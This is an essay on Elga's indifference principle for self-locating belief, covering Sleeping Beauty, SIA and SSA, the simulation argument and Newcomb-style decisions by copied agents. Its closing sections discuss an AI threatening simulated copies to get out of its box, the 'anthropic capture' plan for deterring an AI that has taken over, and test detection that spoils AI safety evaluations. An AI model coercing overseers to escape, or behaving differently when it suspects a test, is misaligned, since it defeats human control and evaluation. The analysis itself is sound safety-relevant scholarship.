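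Premise 2 makes TA nine times as likely as HA, and premise 3 makes TD nine times as likely as HA. TA and TD are therefore equal. By premise 1 they share 90 per cent, so each gets 45 per cent. HA gets a ninth of that, which is 5 per cent, and the remaining 5 per cent goes to HD. Hence

P(I am Al) = P(HA) + P(TA) = 5% + 45% = 50%

Premises 1 and 2 alone do not give this result. Al could satisfy both while being 90 per cent sure that he is Al, with credences of 9 per cent in HA, 81 per cent in TA, 1 per cent in HD and 9 per cent in TD. These credences make HA and TD equally likely, which only premise 3 rules out.

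Elga defends premise 3 with his last case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but let only one person wake. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that he is in HA or TD, so his credence in heads should be the one that premise 3 describes. Elga argues that it should still be 10 per cent, because Al knew the chance of heads when he went to sleep and has "neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss outcome". The person who wakes should therefore be 90 per cent confident that he is the duplicate.

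Suppose he trusted his memories instead. Al had trouble getting to sleep because he knew that tails would put him in a coma. In the morning he would say with relief that he had escaped the coma, and conclude that the coin had landed heads. But the person who wakes would reach this conclusion whichever way the coin landed, and Al could have foreseen that the night before. Elga also rejects the compromise of raising the credence in heads slightly above 10 per cent.

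### Whether premise 3 assumes the conclusion

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept Indifference as a reasonable principle, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. But they think that Elga's argument for it is circular. In their view, Al loses relevant information overnight, because he no longer knows that he is Al. He also gains some when he wakes in Coma, because he learns that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. How this should affect his opinion of the coin depends on how likely he already thought it that he was Al. If that credence is a, his credence in heads on waking in Coma should be

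0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This comes to 10 per cent, as Elga says, if and only if a is 1/2. If a is 9/10, for example, it comes to 50 per cent. They therefore conclude that premise 3 is justified only for someone who has already adopted Indifference.

Elga answered by email, and Azhar and colleagues report the exchange with his permission. He pointed out that the argument is not circular if premise 3 is undefended but has "independent appeal", meaning that it is credible to someone with no prior commitment to Indifference. Elga finds it credible in this way, but Azhar and colleagues do not.

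The formula cannot settle this disagreement. It shows that, given the other premises, premise 3 holds only if the conclusion does, but something similar is true of many good arguments. The argument's force depends on whether people can see that premise 3 is right before they have a view about the conclusion. The story of the relieved sleeper gives them some reason to accept premise 3. If Al is 90 per cent sure that he is Al, then the person who wakes in Coma will be 50 per cent confident of heads whichever way the coin lands, and Al can predict this the evening before, when his own credence is 10 per cent. But Elga cannot treat every predictable change of this sort as a mistake, because on his view Beauty's credence in heads predictably falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

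Darren Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, defends premise 3 with a general principle he calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. According to this thesis, someone who gains or loses only self-locating beliefs, and was not previously uncertain about them, should not change her opinions about what the world is like. Al has lost only the belief that he is Al and gained the belief that it is now the next day, so his credence in heads should stay at 10 per cent. But Bradley also uses the thesis to argue for 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty, and says thirders must reject it. Elga therefore cannot rely on this defence without giving up his earlier conclusion.

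A thirder might instead say that Coma differs from Sleeping Beauty because exactly one person wakes however the coin lands, so neither outcome gains credence from an extra waking. This is true, but it assumes that Al's waking and the duplicate's should count equally, which is the point in dispute.

Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, supports a version of Indifference without using premise 3. Imagine two duplicates in identical rooms, one of whom will soon be in agony. If you think you are probably in the safe room, your duplicate thinks the same about themselves, because they have the same evidence and reason in the same way. Each of you then thinks the other will probably suffer. If you both divide your credence evenly, you no longer disagree. Builes claims only that such a disagreement would be strange, which supports 1/2 but doesn't prove it. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*,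 denies that any way of dividing credence in these cases is rationally compelling, and holds that in practice such credences simply encode our goals.

### Coloured cells and endless duplicates

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, credits Elga with defining more carefully than anyone before him where an indifference principle applies, but still thinks the principle fails.

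In one of Elga's cases, Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student called Dakota and puts the thousand Dakotas in cells numbered 0 to 999. The colours of the cells change so gradually that nobody can tell any cell from the next, but cell 0 is green and cell 500 is red. By Indifference, Dakota should be as confident of being in cell 1 as in cell 0, as confident of being in cell 2 as in cell 1, and so on. It follows that she should be as confident of being in cell 500 as in cell 0, even though she can see that her walls are green.

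The difficulty arises because equal credence is transitive but indistinguishability is not. Weatherson considers two replies perfectly defensible. Elga could deny that neighbouring cells are indistinguishable, or he could count two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. On the second reply, cells 0 and 1 would not be similar, because some cell looks the same as one of them but not the other.

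Weatherson relies more on cases with infinitely many duplicates. Suppose Dr. Evil makes endless copies of a woman called Morgan and writes a serial number on each one's left leg, where she cannot see it. Indifference requires her to give every number the same credence. If that credence were above zero, the total would be infinite, so it must be zero. The credences then add up to zero, although Morgan is certain that she has some number. This violates countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability that one of an endless list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

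The problem gets worse if the Morgans are immortal. Every fifty years Dr. Evil wipes their memories, and he writes the number of wipes so far on their right legs. Suppose Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right. If she learns that her left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers are small enough, so she should be sure that it is not. If she instead learns that her right number is 68, all but 68 of the possible left numbers are large enough, so she should be sure that it is. The same reasoning applies to any other number on either leg. She therefore knows in advance that learning only her left number would make her certain that the answer is no, while learning only her right number would make her certain that it is yes.

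Builes thinks we have independent reasons to doubt countable additivity, and adds that a defender of Indifference can restrict the principle to worlds with finitely many duplicates. This restriction does not help with another of Weatherson's cases. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he is about to roll a fair die. If it lands six, he will torture Odysseus. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him and tell them the same story. He will then roll again to decide whether to torture both duplicates or make two more from each, and will continue like this until he rolls a six.

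Whoever is listening seems to have a one in six chance of torture. But whenever the process stops, Dr. Evil tortures more than half of all the Odysseuses there have been (one of one, two of three, four of seven and so on), so Indifference suggests a credence above 1/2 in being tortured. The process has probability 1 of stopping after finitely many rounds, so the conflict arises in finite worlds too. Someone who keeps Indifference must give up either countable additivity or the one in six figure. Giving up the one in six figure would resemble Lewis's view that Beauty can be 2/3 confident of heads before anyone has tossed the coin.

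### A range of credences instead of one half

Weatherson's main theoretical objection is that Indifference treats uncertainty as if it were risk, a distinction he takes from the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for assigning an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that a range of credences is often the right response to such uncertainty, and that this includes Al's uncertainty about who he is. Al can still treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the same range, such as 20 to 80 per cent.

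This would also undermine premise 3. In Coma, the coin landed heads if and only if the person who wakes is Al, so Weatherson argues that Al's uncertainty about who he is extends to the coin. By Azhar and colleagues' formula, a range of 20 to 80 per cent for being Al gives a range of about 3 to 31 per cent for heads. Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads from 10 per cent, but in Weatherson's view that does not give him a reason to keep it there.

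To support this, Weatherson describes a gambler, Mack, who rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows how Mack bets but nothing about the horses. When she hears that he has won, she knows that the number he rolled is the number of the winning horse. Weatherson thinks that her opinion of the die should become as vague as her opinion of the race. Darren Bradley thinks that her opinion of the race should instead become as precise as her opinion of the die, because information ought to reduce uncertainty. Suppose there are only two horses, and Mack chooses by tossing a coin that is 99 per cent likely to pick Horse 1. When Jane hears that he has won, she has excellent evidence that Horse 1 did.

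Bradley's example counts most strongly against extreme ranges. If Jane's credence in Horse 1 started as a range from 0 to 100 per cent, ordinary updating would leave it unchanged. If it started at 20 to 80 per cent, updating would narrow it to about 96 to 99.7 per cent, which reflects the new evidence. Weatherson told Bradley in correspondence that he prefers an intermediate view of this kind. Bradley still objects that some of the initial vagueness would never go away.

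Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has a range. He did not write the paper as a reply to Weatherson's critique of Indifference, though he borrows the nuclear example from it. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow is a range from 10 to 80 per cent. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming. In dollars, they pay as follows:

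| | Rain | No rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

Elga's main premise is that it is irrational to refuse both bets, since accepting both would leave you $5 better off whatever the weather. A person with a sharp credence never needs to refuse both, because Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60 per cent and Bet B at any credence above 40 per cent. Your range of credences extends below 40 and above 60 per cent, so it is natural to say that you may take or leave each bet, which would allow you to refuse both.

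You could avoid this by betting as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent. But Elga says this defeats the purpose of having a range, because your evidence would then fix exactly what you should pay for a bet. He also rejects rules that make you accept Bet B because you refused Bet A. If you care only about money, having refused Bet A changes nothing you care about when you consider Bet B.

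In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that at least one rule escapes his criticisms. It tells you to calculate the expected result of each option for every credence in your range, and to choose the option whose lowest expected result is highest. If you follow this rule and foresee that you will follow it again, you accept both bets. However, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reply to Elga, arguing that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. (This is Seamus Bradley, not Darren.)

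Even if Elga is right that credences should be sharp, Indifference does not follow. He says that the same evidence may permit several different sharp credences, so sharpness alone does not rule out a credence of 90 per cent in being Al. But sharpness does give 1/2 when combined with Weatherson's own demand that Al treat the two possibilities alike.

### Bias in favour of being the original

One could instead reject equal treatment. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, explore the view that people should be biased against being the deceived person. Their motive comes from cosmology, where some theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and exist for a moment with random experiences. If each ordinary observer has many such duplicates, you cannot consistently accept the theory, follow Indifference and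 think that you are probably an ordinary observer.

With a bias of ten to one, Dr. Evil would be about 91 per cent confident that he is Dr. Evil. But Dogramaci and colleagues find that bias leads to a puzzle much like Sleeping Beauty. Suppose that an undeceived person lives on Monday and a fair coin is tossed that night. If it lands heads, a deceived person lives on Tuesday; if it lands tails, an undeceived person does. If you should think heads and tails equally likely given that it is Monday, a ten to one bias gives each undeceived person a weight of 1 and the deceived person a weight of 0.1, so heads has a total weight of 1.1 and tails a total of 2. Your credence in heads, before you have any evidence about who or when you are, is then 1.1/3.1, or about 35 per cent. If the deceived person has no weight, it is 1/3, which is Elga's answer for Beauty.

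### The brain race

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but he is not entirely comfortable with this, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing, say, 300 brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state of mind matching his own and each set to be tortured if it ever surrendered. When the PDF's message arrived, he could then be Dr. Evil, Dup or any of the 300 brains. By Indifference, he should think it 300/302 likely, or more than 99 per cent, that he is one of the brains. He should therefore hold out, since surrendering would be far more likely to lead to his torture.

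A referee objected that Dr. Evil believes in the brains only because he remembers making them, and that if he trusts this memory he should also trust that he is not one of them. Elga answers, as before, that Dr. Evil can trust his memories of what Dr. Evil did without trusting that he is Dr. Evil.

A bias against believing that he is deceived would not weaken this protection much. Even if Dr. Evil thought he was ten times as likely to be the original as any particular brain, with 300 brains he would still be about 96 per cent confident that he was one of them.

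The PDF could respond by making thousands of brains of its own and threatening to torture any that failed to surrender. Dr. Evil could in turn have made millions. Elga, who credits Stephanie Lewis with the name "brain race", admits he is uncomfortable with the thought that "the fate of the Earth should depend on this kind of brain race".

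## Simulated people, simulated threats and copied AI agents

Other people have applied Elga's two papers to simulated minds and to AI systems that run in many copies. Neither paper is about artificial intelligence. None of the titles on his Princeton University publication list concerns AI, though he co-taught a 2023 course on longtermism and existential risk and co-wrote a 2025 paper on how poorly people make decisions about such risks.

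Elga raised AI at the end of his interview with Carroll. People can reboot an AI or reset it to an earlier state, so he thought an AI should be cautious about believing it is "the first one" rather than a later run, much as Beauty should be cautious about believing it is Monday. He added that an AI in this position might stop trusting its evidence altogether and fall back on what it would believe without any evidence, which would be dangerous if it held power.

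### Counting observers

Indifference divides credence among people in the same possible world. Most of the applications also compare worlds that contain different numbers of people, which Indifference does not cover. Two rules, both named by Nick Bostrom, fill the gap:

- The self-indication assumption (SIA): a world gains credence in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains.
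- The self-sampling assumption (SSA): you should reason as if someone had drawn you at random from the observers in your world, with no bonus for worlds that contain more of them.

As Elga put it to Carroll, SIA favours worlds where *many* observers are like you, and SSA favours worlds where *most* are.

Suppose you begin with equal credence in two worlds. World A contains one person with your experiences, who is not a simulation. World B contains that person and nine simulations with indistinguishable experiences. If you are in world B, Indifference makes it 9/10 likely that you are a simulation. If you keep the two worlds at 1/2 each, your credence that you are a simulation is

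1/2 × 9/10 = 0.45

Under SIA, world B has ten times the weight of world A, so your credence is

10/11 × 9/10 = 9/11

or about 0.82.

SIA gives the thirder's answer in Sleeping Beauty, because the tails world contains two wakings and so gets twice the weight of the heads world. One can also adapt Elga's derivation to the simulations. If learning that you are not a simulation should leave you evenly divided between A and B, then you should give equal credence to being the original in A and being the original in B. Indifference gives each of the nine simulations the same credence as the original in B. There are then eleven equally likely possibilities, and you are a simulation in nine of them. But Elga justified the corresponding step for Beauty by appealing to a fair coin that had not yet been tossed. There is no such coin when A and B are rival theories of the universe, so someone could accept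 1/3 for Beauty and still reject SIA in cosmology. Elga, however, feels bound to accept both 1/3 for Beauty and SIA in cosmology.

SSA's answer depends on who counts as an observer. If only people with your experiences count, everyone counted in either world has your experiences, and the answer is 0.45. If world A also contains nine people with quite different experiences, and they count too, a randomly drawn member of A has only a 1/10 chance of having your experiences. A member of B is certain to have them, so SSA also gives 9/11. Elga described the choice of who counts as a free parameter in the theory.

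### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a story about physicists who are about to run an experiment to decide between two remaining theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely. Elga takes this objection seriously and told Carroll that it "seems like a disaster" for cosmology to depend so heavily on the number of observers. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), Carlsmith argues that SIA is still better than SSA, and that the philosopher's presumptuousness is "a bullet that we should consider biting".

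That is easier to accept if SSA has equally presumptuous consequences, and Carroll and Elga agreed that it has plenty. Elga offered a case that brings this out. According to theory A, there is one person, and a fair coin decides whether she wakes in a red room or a green one. According to theory B, one person wakes in a red room and a hundred wake in green rooms. If you start with equal credence in the theories, your credence in B after seeing the colour of your room should be:

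| | Red | Green |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIA | 67% | 99.5% |
| SSA | 2% | 66% |
| Carroll's rule | 67% | 67% |

Someone who follows SIA and sees green is almost certain of theory B. Someone who follows SSA and sees red almost rules out theory B, since only one of its 101 people sees red. Carroll prefers to compare how likely each theory makes it that at least one observer has exactly his experiences, a view close to one proposed by the statistician Radford Neal. Whichever colour he sees, theory B guarantees such an observer and theory A gives an even chance of one. Elga had not thought this view through, but he liked that adding duplicates does not make its verdicts ever more extreme. Carroll's rule still favours large universes over small ones, up to the point where an observer like him is certain to exist.

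### The simulation argument

In 2003 Bostrom argued that technologically advanced civilisations could run enormous numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors. Unless almost all civilisations die out before they can do this, or almost all survivors choose not to, most people with human-like experiences are simulations. Bostrom concluded that anyone who believes most such people are simulations should think they are probably one themselves.

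The last step relies on a broader principle of indifference than Elga's. Under Bostrom's principle, if a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulations, and you have no further evidence about which kind you are, your credence that you are a simulation should be x. Simulated Roman soldiers count towards x, although their experiences are nothing like yours. Under Elga's principle, only simulations in exactly your state of mind would count.

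Bostrom defended the broader principle with an example from genetics. If 60 per cent of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it, even though your life differs from everyone else's. This is a good reason to think that exact duplication isn't always necessary. But geneticists can sample a population that you already know you belong to, and no one has sampled a population of simulated and unsimulated people.

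Jonathan Birch objected in 2013 that Bostrom's argument requires selective scepticism. Bostrom uses our evidence about physics to estimate how much computing power an advanced civilisation could have, but he does not let us use our evidence that we have biological bodies. Birch sees no good reason to trust the first and not the second, since if we are simulations, we may never have observed the physical world that contains the computers. Dr. Evil does not have this problem, because the message about the duplicate is reliable whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup.

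Carlsmith prefers versions of the simulation argument that do not rely on empirical assumptions, such as assumptions about how much computing power advanced civilisations have. He concludes that we should be highly confident that simulated people of certain types do not greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, that we are simulations, or both. An argument without assumptions about computing power is less exposed to Birch's objection, but we still have to decide how likely it is that simulated people are in the majority.

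Elga told Carroll that he feels roughly the same about the simulation argument as about the worry that we are Boltzmann brains, which form by chance. Both arguments seem to undermine themselves. If you are a Boltzmann brain, you never studied cosmology, so you have no reason to believe the theory that led you to think you were one. Elga doubts that this removes the problem, and he explains why with an example from the philosopher Roger White. You point an X-ray machine at itself, and the picture shows nothing inside but a fried egg. If the machine works, it contains only a fried egg and so can't work, and if it doesn't work, you should ignore the picture. Instead of going back and forth forever, you can stop trusting the machine and admit that you don't know what is inside it.

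The same applies to simulations. Birch may be right that we cannot use our physics to show that we are probably simulations, but it would not follow that we can trust our physics again. We might instead have to admit that we know very little about the world. Elga dislikes this outcome but thinks it is at least stable.

### Threats against copies

In 2010 users of the forum LessWrong discussed an imagined AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its listener unless he lets it out of its box, and one commenter cited Elga's Dr. Evil paper. If the listener is sure that a million copies of him are hearing the same threat, Indifference implies that he should be almost certain he is one of them, but it doesn't settle whether he should give in.

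Unlike Dr. Evil, who cannot doubt his message, the AI's listener has only the AI's word that the copies exist. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the million copies exist, before taking their number into account. If he keeps that credence fixed and divides it among the people he might be, his chance of being a copy is about 0.1 per cent. If he follows SIA, he gives the world with the copies about a million times more weight, because it has about a million times as many observers in his situation, and his chance of being a copy rises to 99.9 per cent. The AI could therefore frighten a follower of SIA just by claiming a larger number of copies, unless he found larger numbers correspondingly harder to believe.

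He also has to believe that the AI would carry out the threat. Once he has refused, torturing the copies would use computing power without getting the AI out of the box. The AI would have a reason to do it only if it had committed itself beforehand, wanted a reputation for keeping its word, or enjoyed the torture.

The copies may also be too unlike the listener for Elga's principle to apply, since it requires them to share his apparent memories as well as his present surroundings. An AI that knows him only from an hour of typed conversation could not reconstruct his childhood. It could invent one for each copy, but the copies would then differ from him in ways he could notice by thinking about his own past. To conclude that he was probably a copy, he would need something closer to Bostrom's broader principle. An AI with a detailed scan of his brain would be a more serious threat.

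Even a listener who thinks he is probably a copy may have good reason to refuse. A copy cannot release the AI, so his choice affects only him. If the listener is the original, releasing a dangerous AI could harm everyone else. Dr. Evil, by contrast, gives up only his own plans by surrendering, and he saves the Earth.

A known policy of refusing such threats could deter them, because an AI that can simulate the listener accurately can also predict that he will refuse and that it would gain nothing by threatening him. The policy works only if the AI learns of it in time and cares about the result. It would not deter an AI that had already committed itself to threatening everyone, whatever their policies, so each side has a motive to commit itself first. The policy may also be hard to keep. Once the threat has arrived, a listener who thinks he is probably a copy can save himself by giving in,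 even if it was sensible to resolve beforehand never to do so. Elga's conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender applies to this later moment, not to the choice of a policy beforehand.

### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

The same uncertainty might make a powerful AI behave well. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and notes that Bostrom later called it "anthropic capture".

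Matolcsi's plan depends on humanity building, in some possible future, a superintelligent AI that shares human goals. Our descendants would then simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, and watch what an AI did after taking over one of them. If it left the humans unharmed and altered its own code so that it would never harm them, it would receive ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise it could expect at most a server to run on. It would have to alter its code before it became clever enough to work out whether its world was real.

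An AI that had really taken over the Earth could not rule out being in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and expects the simulators to keep their promise. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation, so it should spare us if its credence in being simulated is above 1/11. An AI that mainly wanted to survive would have even more reason to cooperate, since one extra planet would be of little use to it.

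Indifference alone does not determine how likely the AI is to be in a simulation. If there is only one Earth, the AI defeats humanity in one possible world, and humanity succeeds and runs the simulations in another. Suppose the AI gives humanity a 1 per cent chance of success and expects successful humans to run a thousand simulations of an AI in exactly its state. If it leaves its credences in the two worlds unchanged, it has credence 1 per cent in being simulated and takes the Earth. If it reasons like a thirder and follows SIA, it multiplies the weight of the world with simulations by a thousand. The ratio of simulated to real is then 10 to 0.99, so it has credence 91 per cent in being simulated and spares us.

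Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had argued against hopes of this kind. According to Matolcsi, Soares doubts that simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans, and suspects that successful humans would rather use their resources for other things. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants have at least as much reason as anyone to simulate this period, and that only a few of them would have to contribute resources. He promises to be one of them, and says he published the post mainly so that an AI might read it.

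Soares also points out that a 20 per cent credence in success does not mean that humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches of a many-worlds universe, because the outcome may already be nearly settled. If we are 75 even-odds coincidences away from success, the successful branches have less than a billionth of a billionth of the total weight, and people there could hardly secure a single star for the rest of us. Matolcsi answers that we could count branches from 200 years ago, when more outcomes were open. He reports that Soares grudgingly accepted that a version of the plan might work, but he does not consider it a surefire defence. Elga's remark about distrustful AIs suggests a further difficulty, since an AI that seriously suspects it is in a simulation may also doubt what it has read about the simulators' intentions.

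### Copied agents and Newcomb's problem

AI agents can be in Beauty's position without any drug. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give several examples in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A company may run the same program for many users, with no copy knowing what the others know. It may make an agent forget sensitive data. Someone may test an agent in a simulation before trusting it in the real world, where it will have no memory of the test. In each case we can treat the copies or runs as a single agent that forgets. There are two known ways to ensure that such an agent has no reason to depart from the best plan it could have made in advance. It can combine the thirder's credences with causal decision theory, or the double halfer's with evidential decision theory.

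The choice of credences also matters in Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory normally favours taking both, because your choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

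Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine what happens if you might be a simulation that the predictor is running to make its prediction. If you are, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. If you are not, it costs you $1,000. With credence 1/2 in each, causal decision theory favours one box by

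(1/2 × $1,000,000) − (1/2 × $1,000) = $499,500

Any credence above 1/1001 in being the simulation is enough to favor taking one box. This calculation depends on the simulated agent caring how much money the real one gets. Dr. Evil, who is indifferent to his duplicate, would need some other reason to take one box.

If the predictor is only 75 per cent accurate, the problem resembles Sleeping Beauty. Cooper and colleagues imagine that the predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads it fills the box at random, and after tails it simulates you and follows your simulated choice. You choose once after heads and twice after tails. Halfers assign credence 1/4 to being the simulation, and thirders assign 1/3.

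With $1,000 in the transparent box, the causal thirder and the causal halfer should both take one box. If it contains $400,000 instead, the best advance policy is still to take one box, which is worth $750,000 on average, compared with $650,000 for taking both. A causal thirder also takes one box, since a 1/3 chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain outweighs a 2/3 chance of losing $400,000. A causal halfer takes both, because a 1/4 chance of the gain is worth $250,000 and a 3/4 chance of the loss costs $300,000. This fits Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 proof that, when all the copies are exact, the best advance policy is always one that a causal thirder can follow without wanting to deviate.

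Cooper and colleagues extend this result to people and predictors whose behaviour depends on yours in more complicated ways. In one example, Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin, Theodora, who will face the same decision twice because a drug makes her forget the first time. Theodora's choices follow Dorothea's only loosely. Dorothea can treat each choice as if Theodora had simulated her three times, then done what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. This gives six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has credence 6/7 that she is a simulation.

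Her best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88. Cooper and colleagues show that a causal thirder could follow this policy without wanting to deviate. But she could also settle on always testifying, or on cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all. Having the right credences therefore doesn't guarantee that she will find the best policy.

Another limit is that the method requires that small changes in your policy never produce sudden jumps in how others behave. A predictor that rewards only people who are *certain* to take one box would violate this condition. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some cases with such jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes causal decision theory compatible with the best advance policy. They also assume that, once everyone's policy is fixed, any randomising happens independently on each occasion,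 and show that they cannot drop this assumption.

They suggest that you should perhaps identify with a prediction even if the predictor does not simulate you, because the prediction matches what you do. This goes well beyond Elga's principle, since a statistical forecast presumably has no subjective experience.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, divides the cases differently. He describes feasible versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. Evidential decision theory favours one box in these cases whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, but Neal argues that you should take both. He thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, you could not tell whether you were the simulation, and causal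 decision theory would favour one box. If the simulations were unreliable and the predictor ran several, you might do best to choose at random.

So Neal can disagree with Cooper and colleagues about a predictor that is 75 per cent accurate. If the predictor relies on statistics, Neal would take both boxes, while someone who identifies with the prediction would take one.

Finding the best policy can be difficult even when no one disputes the credences. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 61 test problems for forgetful agents, some of which model safety tests where an AI cannot tell a simulation from the real world. Such tests are useful only if the AI cannot tell the difference; Volkswagen defeated emissions tests with software that detected when a car was being tested. A leading commercial program for finding the best policy failed on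 all but tiny problems, so the researchers looked for policies from which a causal thirder would not want to deviate. Regret matching, a family of methods previously used mainly for two-player games such as poker, often found such policies orders of magnitude faster than standard methods.
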